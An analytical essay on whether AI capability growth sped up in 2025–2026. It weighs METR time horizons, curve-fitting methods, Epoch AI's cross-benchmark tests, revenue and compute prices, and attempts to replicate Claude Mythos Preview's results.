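The fastest trend came closest both times, which counts in its favour. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even the slowest trend's prediction falls well inside it. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that METR gave a similar warning about Mythos Preview, whose horizon was near the top of the range METR's tasks could measure.

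The *AI 2027* scenario included a faster-than-exponential curve on which AI would reach a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. None did, but Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the spring of 2026, according to Naam. Getting there from 25 minutes took about eight months, whereas it would have taken almost two years at the original exponential's rate of one doubling every seven months. A reader who switched from the faster curve to the original exponential in August would have replaced a forecast that was much too fast for 2025 with one that was much too slow for the months that followed.

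### The case for a levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's claim that the turning point, after which growth slows, would lie far in the future. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, in minutes, of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025. They still considered continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were.

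They also proposed a model with two parts, which in simplified form is:

horizon = base ability × (1 + gain from reasoning)

Base ability and the gain from reasoning each follow a separate logistic curve, and the gain is zero for models that do not reason before they answer. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and the gain from reasoning was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

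The idea behind this model is sound. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points grows rapidly until the last turning point and then flattens. A long, nearly exponential trend can therefore come from several technologies that each level off. The trend would continue only as long as new technologies kept arriving, and we can't tell whether they will by fitting a curve to past data.

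The evidence for the particular curves is weaker. Ge and colleagues compared five fits by their average squared error, in square minutes:

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

These in-sample errors measure how well each curve matches the same 15 models that Ge and colleagues used to fit it. The single logistic also has three constants, compared with two in METR's curve.

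The larger problem is that the comparison measures errors in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of five minutes would add only 29. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 2025 models. A logistic curve that has this turning point and passes close to those models puts GPT-4's horizon well under a minute, but this adds little to its total error. The single logistic was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where being wrong by a factor of five counts equally for a weak model and a strong one.

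The last row of the table also shows that the fitting method affected the scores. The model with two exponential parts becomes an ordinary exponential if the gain from reasoning is set close to zero, so it could have matched METR's score of 340 if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimise the same error. They instead fitted the two-part models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, and they acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison unfair. The score of 2,875 is therefore poor evidence against exponential growth.

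Later models give a better test. A logistic curve reaches half of its ceiling at the turning point. On the old tasks, the best horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 in July, so the ceiling must be a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025 and not among the 15, was 289 minutes, but its interval began at 110, so it did not refute the curve. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, came close to refuting it. The new tasks raised no model's horizon by more than 55%, and raising the ceiling by that much still leaves it below five and a half hours. Mythos Preview then reached about three times that.

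The two-part model is harder to test because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Both forecasts were already too low by February, when doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about four hours, a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. After July the model predicts a plateau, which does not fit the continuing exponential growth on some tasks in METR's November update.

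*Think Fast* (2026) provides separate evidence on whether base ability levelled off. It found that the horizons of models that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps doubled every 373 days, compared with every 182 days for agents on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, and a line through several years of data could hide a recent flattening. But the result suggests that ability without written reasoning kept growing, though more slowly than ability with it.

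### The "jolt" test

Fitting whole curves takes a lot of data, so some researchers look for a local sign of faster-than-exponential growth. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes the third derivative of capability. The first derivative is the speed of improvement, the second is the acceleration, and the third, which Orban calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive jolt.

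That definition is too broad. An ordinary exponential, C = e^(kt), has a third derivative of k³e^(kt), which is always positive. The third derivative of C = t³ is also always positive, even though that curve's doubling time keeps getting longer. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt is not enough for doubling times to shrink, but a test for C‴ above zero would still detect a jolt in any steadily exponential technology.

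Orban also defines a normalised measure, which is more useful:

J = (C‴ × C) / (C′ × C″)

For an exponential, the numerator and denominator are both k³e^(2kt), so J is exactly 1. For t³, J is one third. For a simple hyperbola, C = K/(s − t), the first three derivatives are K/(s − t)², 2K/(s − t)³ and 6K/(s − t)⁴, so J is 6/2 = 3. J should therefore be compared with 1 rather than 0.

J is hard to measure because estimating a third derivative takes at least four measurements. If they are evenly spaced and have independent errors, the error in the combined result is about 4.5 times that of a single measurement. Orban suggests smoothing the data first, but smoothed curves are least reliable at their ends, where the recent models are. A simpler test is whether a plot of the logarithm of capability against time bends upward. This needs only a second derivative, although the example at the start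 of this section shows that even this is difficult to detect in two years.

Orban tested a detector on simulated data, some of which contained jolts. The detector combined several features of the curve, including how long a pattern lasted. With low noise, it caught 95% of the jolts and gave false alarms in 5% of the series without one. With high noise, it caught 85% and gave false alarms in 15%. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how common jolts are. If one series in ten contains a jolt, then out of 1,000 noisy series, the detector would correctly flag 85 of the 100 with a jolt and wrongly flag 135 of the other 900. An alarm would be right about 39% of the time, compared with 68% with low noise.

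In the simulations, an alarm under high noise has a likelihood ratio of 5.7. That would make it better evidence than most announcements, but only if real data resemble the simulations. Orban did not run the detector on real benchmark scores, for lack of suitable long series. Real scores come from tests that saturate, task suites that change, and charts that show only record-setting models. Each of these can bend a curve even when the pace of progress is constant.

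### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord argues that it is usually a mistake to fit a hyperbola to data with shrinking doubling times and announce the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Many writers would do this if the data one day showed that pattern.

It comes from a common equation for AI that helps to improve AI, in which A is capability and k and r are constants:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

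When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. All faster-than-exponential growth in this family of curves leads to a singularity, but that is a consequence of choosing this family. If the rate of change is k × A × log(A) instead, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A might go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the one after. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

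Ord's main argument is that an AI system cannot improve its successor continuously, because designing, training and testing one takes time. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the generation time. If every generation takes a month, there are only 12 in a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one, however large they are. For a singularity, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Generations of one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit into two years, but generations of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their sum grows without limit. The improvements themselves need not get bigger, provided they don't shrink so fast that capability stays below some limit.

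Generation time differs from doubling time. If each monthly generation multiplied capability by more than the last, the doubling time would fall towards zero, but there would still be no singularity. As Ord points out, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next therefore does not indicate hyperbolic growth. If the monthly growth rate kept rising in this way, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite.

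Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are quick, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, but they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Better methods for training a new model take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. If there is a shortest possible generation, Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would be exponential at first, then faster than exponential as AI takes over the research and shortens each generation, then exponential again at a higher rate, and finally logistic as it nears a ceiling.

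In the example with shrinking doublings, the next doubling always takes a tenth of the time left before month 70. By month 60, it takes one month. If doublings could get no shorter, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold over the next ten months instead of becoming infinite. Data from the first five years would be the same in both cases. Ord therefore recommends measuring generation times directly, since a capability curve does not reveal them.

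The choice of measure also affects whether a growth curve has a singularity. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, but it cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that reaches infinity also reaches infinity. Using a percentage score can remove one, since the score cannot exceed 100%. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. If METR could build and time tasks of any length, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model completed every task of the kind in the suite, and the model could still be bad at work the suite doesn't cover.

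## Whether the change shows up across different tasks

Even a growth curve that fits METR's tasks well describes progress only on those tasks. To conclude that AI in general has changed pace, a reader needs to see the change on different kinds of tasks, preferably including some on which no developer has been trying to improve performance.

### Why one benchmark isn't enough

Developers' choices about what to improve affect benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on individual benchmarks with the scores they predicted from a single capability number for each model. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This is weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. If a company moves its effort into coding, its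 coding scores will rise faster even if its overall progress doesn't speed up.

The software around a model can affect its score almost as much as the model itself does. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. Both scores are far above the launch results, but about 37 points of the higher one came from the adapter.

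A test can also go from impossible to easy too quickly to show a trend. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Hacking ability clearly crossed a threshold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the test can't show whether it improved faster than earlier progress implied. It also can't measure any further improvement. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, so that test can't measure much more improvement either.

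Adding more benchmarks helps less than one might expect, because a new training method that suits programming will lift ten programming tests together. Suppose n tests each have an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If each test has variance σ², the average of ten independent tests has variance 0.1σ². If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.64σ², which is higher than the 0.5σ² for two independent tests. With a thousand such correlated tests, it would still be above 0.6σ².

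### Epoch AI's four measures

The most systematic check so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from models' answers to individual questions on several maths tests;
- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems.

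Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term to a hyperbola. The time horizons were on a log scale, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

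The choice of models can create a bend, so the researchers also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, one by carrying the current record forward and the other by drawing a line from each record to the next. This last version prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

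They compared the curves using expanding-window validation, mainly with forecasts of the next six months, a period they had chosen beforehand. They then removed individual observations, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This held for all four ways of preparing the data. However, some of the steepening curves forecast almost as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but not of exactly how much or whether it is still speeding up.

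WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line forecast its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on working under such limits. The other is that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a bend reliably. If the first is right, part of the acceleration on other tests comes from models getting better at using tools and repeated attempts, which would help in some kinds of work and not in others. If the second is right, WeirdML may have accelerated too.

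The three positive results are also weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath questions feed into both the ECI and the maths index, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Epoch AI warns that the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

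### The size and date of the break

Epoch AI also looked for a single change in how fast the best ECI score was rising, and estimated that growth became 90% faster in April 2024. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. If the time horizon follows capability in the way Ho and colleagues' formula describes, the two percentages should be the same, so the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain they are.

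The April date also fits a little poorly with the view that reasoning models caused the change, because OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, that September. One strong release can easily move an estimated break by a few months, which may be why the estimate came out so early. The best score rose by only 1.5 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Less than seven weeks later, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which does not reason before answering, scored 5 points higher.

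The old slope is less certain than the new one. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from about 115 to 133 points, while the one for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, runs from 152 to 158. If GPT-4 was a few points weaker than its central estimate, progress from its release to April 2024 was faster than estimated and the acceleration was smaller.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the broadest comparison of different kinds of task. It uses nine existing benchmarks and estimates how long their tasks take people. Where only an overall score was available, it assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it did on METR's own suite. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the resulting time horizons were usually within 25% of the originals.

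| Kind of task | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

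Horizons in computer use are 50 times shorter, but that gap is only 5.6 doublings, or just under two years if horizons double every four months.

Video length had little effect on difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extrapolating that trend would have given it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, because OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs.

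METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This supports the view that rapid progress extends beyond METR's own tasks, but it is weak evidence of a change of pace, because many fields can improve exponentially for years without the growth rate rising in any of them. The sample also favors AI. As METR points out, people may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and the tests hardly cover the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

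Later results are still very uneven. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, while a top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. METR still expects time horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Data on real work are beginning to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

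Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because by October success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The 80% figures lie far outside the range OpenAI measured and could easily be wrong. Still, they suggest how Naam could find that the company's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, even though agents were rapidly getting better at long tasks.

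### Judging research proposals

If the recent gains depend on answers that a computer can check, they should be smaller on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on one such task, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

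The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others all scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on tests of agents. The lowest score was about 41%.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. That is too imprecise to rank most of the models reliably or to rule out a modest improvement over time. But the scores show no sign of the rapid gains that the same models made on other tasks.

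The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research, and adding more pairs wouldn't fix that. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Some of the models' errors also look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

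A study of complete research projects points the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing resources and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. The study covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers.

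Models do much better when experiments return a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, chosen to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. The models designed a series of experiments, which a separate AI carried out. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computation on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The contrast with TASTE fits Epoch AI's warning, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to prove that verifiability is the reason.

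### Whether equal steps are equal

Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that equal steps on a scale are equal amounts of capability. Temperature scales have this property, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as one from 20 to 30. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher score usually means a better model, but the size of the gap between scores depends on choices the scale's designers made.

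METR's time horizon estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, this one minor update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Using a logarithmic scale avoids that absurd conclusion, but treating each doubling as an equal step is also a choice.

The ECI's steps depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores about equally well. According to the essay, though, changing the curve would make little difference to the overall picture.

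Its more serious concern is that people design benchmarks around current models. From 2024 on, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. In the ECI's calculations, these newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the index gave more weight to what reasoning models do best, it would overstate how much their general ability has grown.

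METR's suite may have a similar fault. It combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short set. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up there. The ECI and the time horizon would then agree because both are distorted in the same way. WeirdML V2 is a single test rather than a combination of two sets, which is a third possible reason why it showed no acceleration.

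The essay's author concedes that the evidence fits a real acceleration equally well. Models that trail the frontier could help tell the two explanations apart. A fault in the scale bends the trend at a certain score, so weaker developers' models should show the bend later, when they reach that score. A real change that affected all developers would show up at about the same date, whatever their scores. In Epoch AI's separate lines, non-reasoning models kept improving slowly. If the scale were simply stretched above a certain score, they should also have appeared to speed up once they passed it. This is only partial evidence against a fault in the scale, because an index tilted towards reasoning would also hold down their scores.

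TasteVal shows that an apparent change of pace can depend on the choice of scale. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same experiments in two ways. The first score is the amount of computation the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the amount the model needed. Among frontier models, it doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. The second score, the quality of the model's final result regardless of computation, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

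Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to a final result in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to get 90% of the way scores 0.25 on computation, while one that matches the expert's final result in the same 40 hours scores 1, so an 11% better result quadruples the computation score. Models' ability to save computation may have accelerated, which would matter to a company short of chips. But saying that their research ability in general had accelerated, without naming the scale, would be misleading.

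### Witkin's case against METR's data

Other critics accept that hours are a sensible unit but question how METR measured them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer must be able to score them and few have serious consequences for a single mistake. In the data he examined, no model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. About a third of the tasks in the main software set also had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

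Witkin also criticizes the human sample. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. The 97 software tasks in the suite had 286 successful human attempts, about three each. METR also paid people by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

Some of these points are hard to dispute, and METR has conceded several. It says a horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do than to what an experienced employee could, and that its tasks mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a person's full day of work.

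METR also offered bonuses, which weakened the incentive to work slowly. On a task that took people two hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would receive an extra $75 for succeeding and another $150 for being the fastest. Working an hour longer would earn them $75 but could lose them the $150 bonus.

The criticisms also matter less for judging a change of pace than for measuring the horizon itself. The robustness check of METR's trend showed that an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. If the error instead grew with length, so that each tenfold increase in true length looked like a twentyfold one, the measured doubling time would be too short. But it would be too short by the same proportion before and after 2024, so the ratio of the slopes would still be right. Only an error that sets in at a particular length can look like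 an acceleration, so the point where METR's short and long tasks meet deserves more attention than its hourly rates.

Public solutions could cause such an error if newer models had memorised more of them. The small number of tasks is another risk. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. On those tasks alone, solving one more would raise a model's success rate by 7 percentage points, which near the 50% mark means a horizon about 40% longer. The rest of the suite dilutes the effect, but a developer that happened to train its model on a few similar tasks could still change the measured trend.

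### Revenue and the price of computing

Revenue avoids some of these problems because nobody has to invent a unit for it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

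A change in the mix of companies can by itself produce an apparent acceleration like this one. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies earn $10 billion and $1 billion and keep growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total, or slow to OpenAI's rate when it had less market share left to take.

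Growth over a few months is an even less reliable guide. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is an annual rate of 81-fold. If it had grown 2.7-fold instead, the annual rate would have been only 53-fold. Revenue can also rise long after the models improve, as customers find uses for existing abilities.

The price of computing is a more indirect indicator. Todd reasons that if AI could fully replace a remote worker, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent, and Todd thinks the price could move towards a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Computing normally got about 30% cheaper each year, but its price rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote in spring 2026.

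The price increase doesn't seem to have come from a fall in supply. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Demand must have grown very quickly for old chips to become more expensive while much better ones were arriving. But popular coding agents could have caused that growth without any change in how fast models were improving, and Todd thought the price increase might be temporary.

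Prices will also become harder to interpret. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow more slowly, partly because Nvidia's next generation of chips should run agents about 2.2 times as fast as the current one, while the last upgrade brought an eightfold gain. If demand keeps growing at its current rate, computing could become more expensive even if AI improves at a constant pace.

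## Whether the result repeats

Even a jump that shows up on many kinds of task may come from a single unusual model. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend, and no similar model yet existed when observers had to judge whether the pace had changed. The obvious check is to repeat the result, which can be done in four ways that each rule out a different error.

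### Four kinds of repetition

Testing the same model again on the same test rules out luck and faults in a particular run, and it can make an apparent jump larger as well as smaller. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026 with a test in which models try to make a small language model train faster. The results depended on the type of processor, and earlier runs had used whichever one they happened to get. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, with about 30 trials per model, Claude Opus 4.6's speed-up barely changed, from 30.1-fold to 30.8-fold. Mythos Preview's rose from 42.4-fold to 60.8-fold, so its lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 41% to 98%.

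Another group that runs the same test can catch errors in the developer's set-up and has less reason to publish only flattering results, but it will reproduce any fault in the test itself. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis based on public figures, describes such a fault in the coding test SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found 82 flawed, mostly because the automatic checks required details that the problem did not mention. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it failed only about 30 problems and must have passed more than half of the flawed ones. Memorised solutions could explain this, although Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's improvement. An outside group would get the same score even if memorisation had inflated it.

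Testing the model on a fresh set of similar tasks guards against memorisation and the chance that the original questions happened to suit the model. Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, but only about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of coding problems chosen to be less likely to appear in training data. Even SWE-bench Pro may not have been fresh enough, because Anthropic's estimates of how likely the model was to have memorised each solution were slightly higher for it than for SWE-bench Verified.

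The last kind of repetition is the same pattern appearing in later models. A model's result can hold up in every retest, by any group and on any tasks, and still be a one-time exception, so readers can't tell whether it began a new trend until later models have been tested.

### A slope drawn through one model

Anthropic's evidence of a change came from the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses the same statistical method, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal, so its scores are not comparable with those of the public index. Anthropic plotted the scores of its record-setting models, chose a date for the break, fitted separate lines before and after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

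The slope ratio depended heavily on the date chosen for the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind two of the ratios. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

The higher ratio depends on just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. With so short a gap, each extra point in Mythos Preview's score adds about 6 points a year to the slope. An error of three points, which is well within the uncertainty Anthropic reports for its recent models, would change the slope by about 18 points a year, more than the entire old slope. The announcement date matters just as much. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the ratio would have been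 about 2.9. Anthropic had already begun using an early version internally on 24 February, so the right date to plot is debatable.

Anthropic made two sensible checks. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio moved. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, in case the newest model always looks like a break when it first appears. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method, and nobody knew whether it would continue.

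Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. It scored about 1 point above the old trend line on the AECI, within the normal error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year in that analysis, those gaps equal about one month and five months of progress.

This was weaker evidence against a new trend than it looked, because Opus models belong to a cheaper class than Mythos, and Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help with it. But it did show that whatever had improved Mythos Preview had not yet improved the company's other models. The slope ratio could not reflect this because it counts only models that set a record. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so the ratio did not change, and it did not change in May either, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

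### What outsiders found

Anthropic's AECI chart put Mythos five to seven months ahead of the company's earlier models, but it included only Anthropic's models, so it could not show whether the whole field had advanced or one company had caught up. *How good is Mythos?* therefore estimated the model's score on the public index, using Epoch AI's code and the benchmarks for which Anthropic had published results. The estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks raised the lead to two months.

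Both results can be right. Opus 4.6 had a public score of 155.2, so Anthropic gained about 5 points in two months. At its recent rate of 14 points a year, the field would take more than four months to gain that much. Most of Anthropic's gain brought it up to the existing trend for the best models from all companies. However, this new calculation used Mythos Preview scores that Anthropic had produced, so it was not a new test.

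Outside groups ran their own hacking tests, and the results at first seemed to weaken the claims. *How good is Mythos?* combined results from the UK's AI Security Institute and Microsoft with public benchmark scores, and found that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within weeks of Mythos Preview, was slightly further ahead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a very different answer in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. One reason Epoch AI gives for the earlier confusion is that some outsiders had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was so much weaker than the one Anthropic released to its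 partners in April that they were, in effect, testing a different model.

The other reason was saturation. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated that near-tie as its strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI considers CyberGym almost saturated. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.8 shows that models with similar CyberGym scores can differ widely on a harder test. Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym, close behind Mythos Preview. On the harder ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for each attempt to turn a flaw into a working attack, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45 and Mythos Preview averaged 9.90.

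Epoch AI's index covers a single field and mostly tests one skill within it, attacking known flaws. The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

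### When a model outruns the test

METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The longest tasks in its suite take people about 30 hours, well below the top of that interval.

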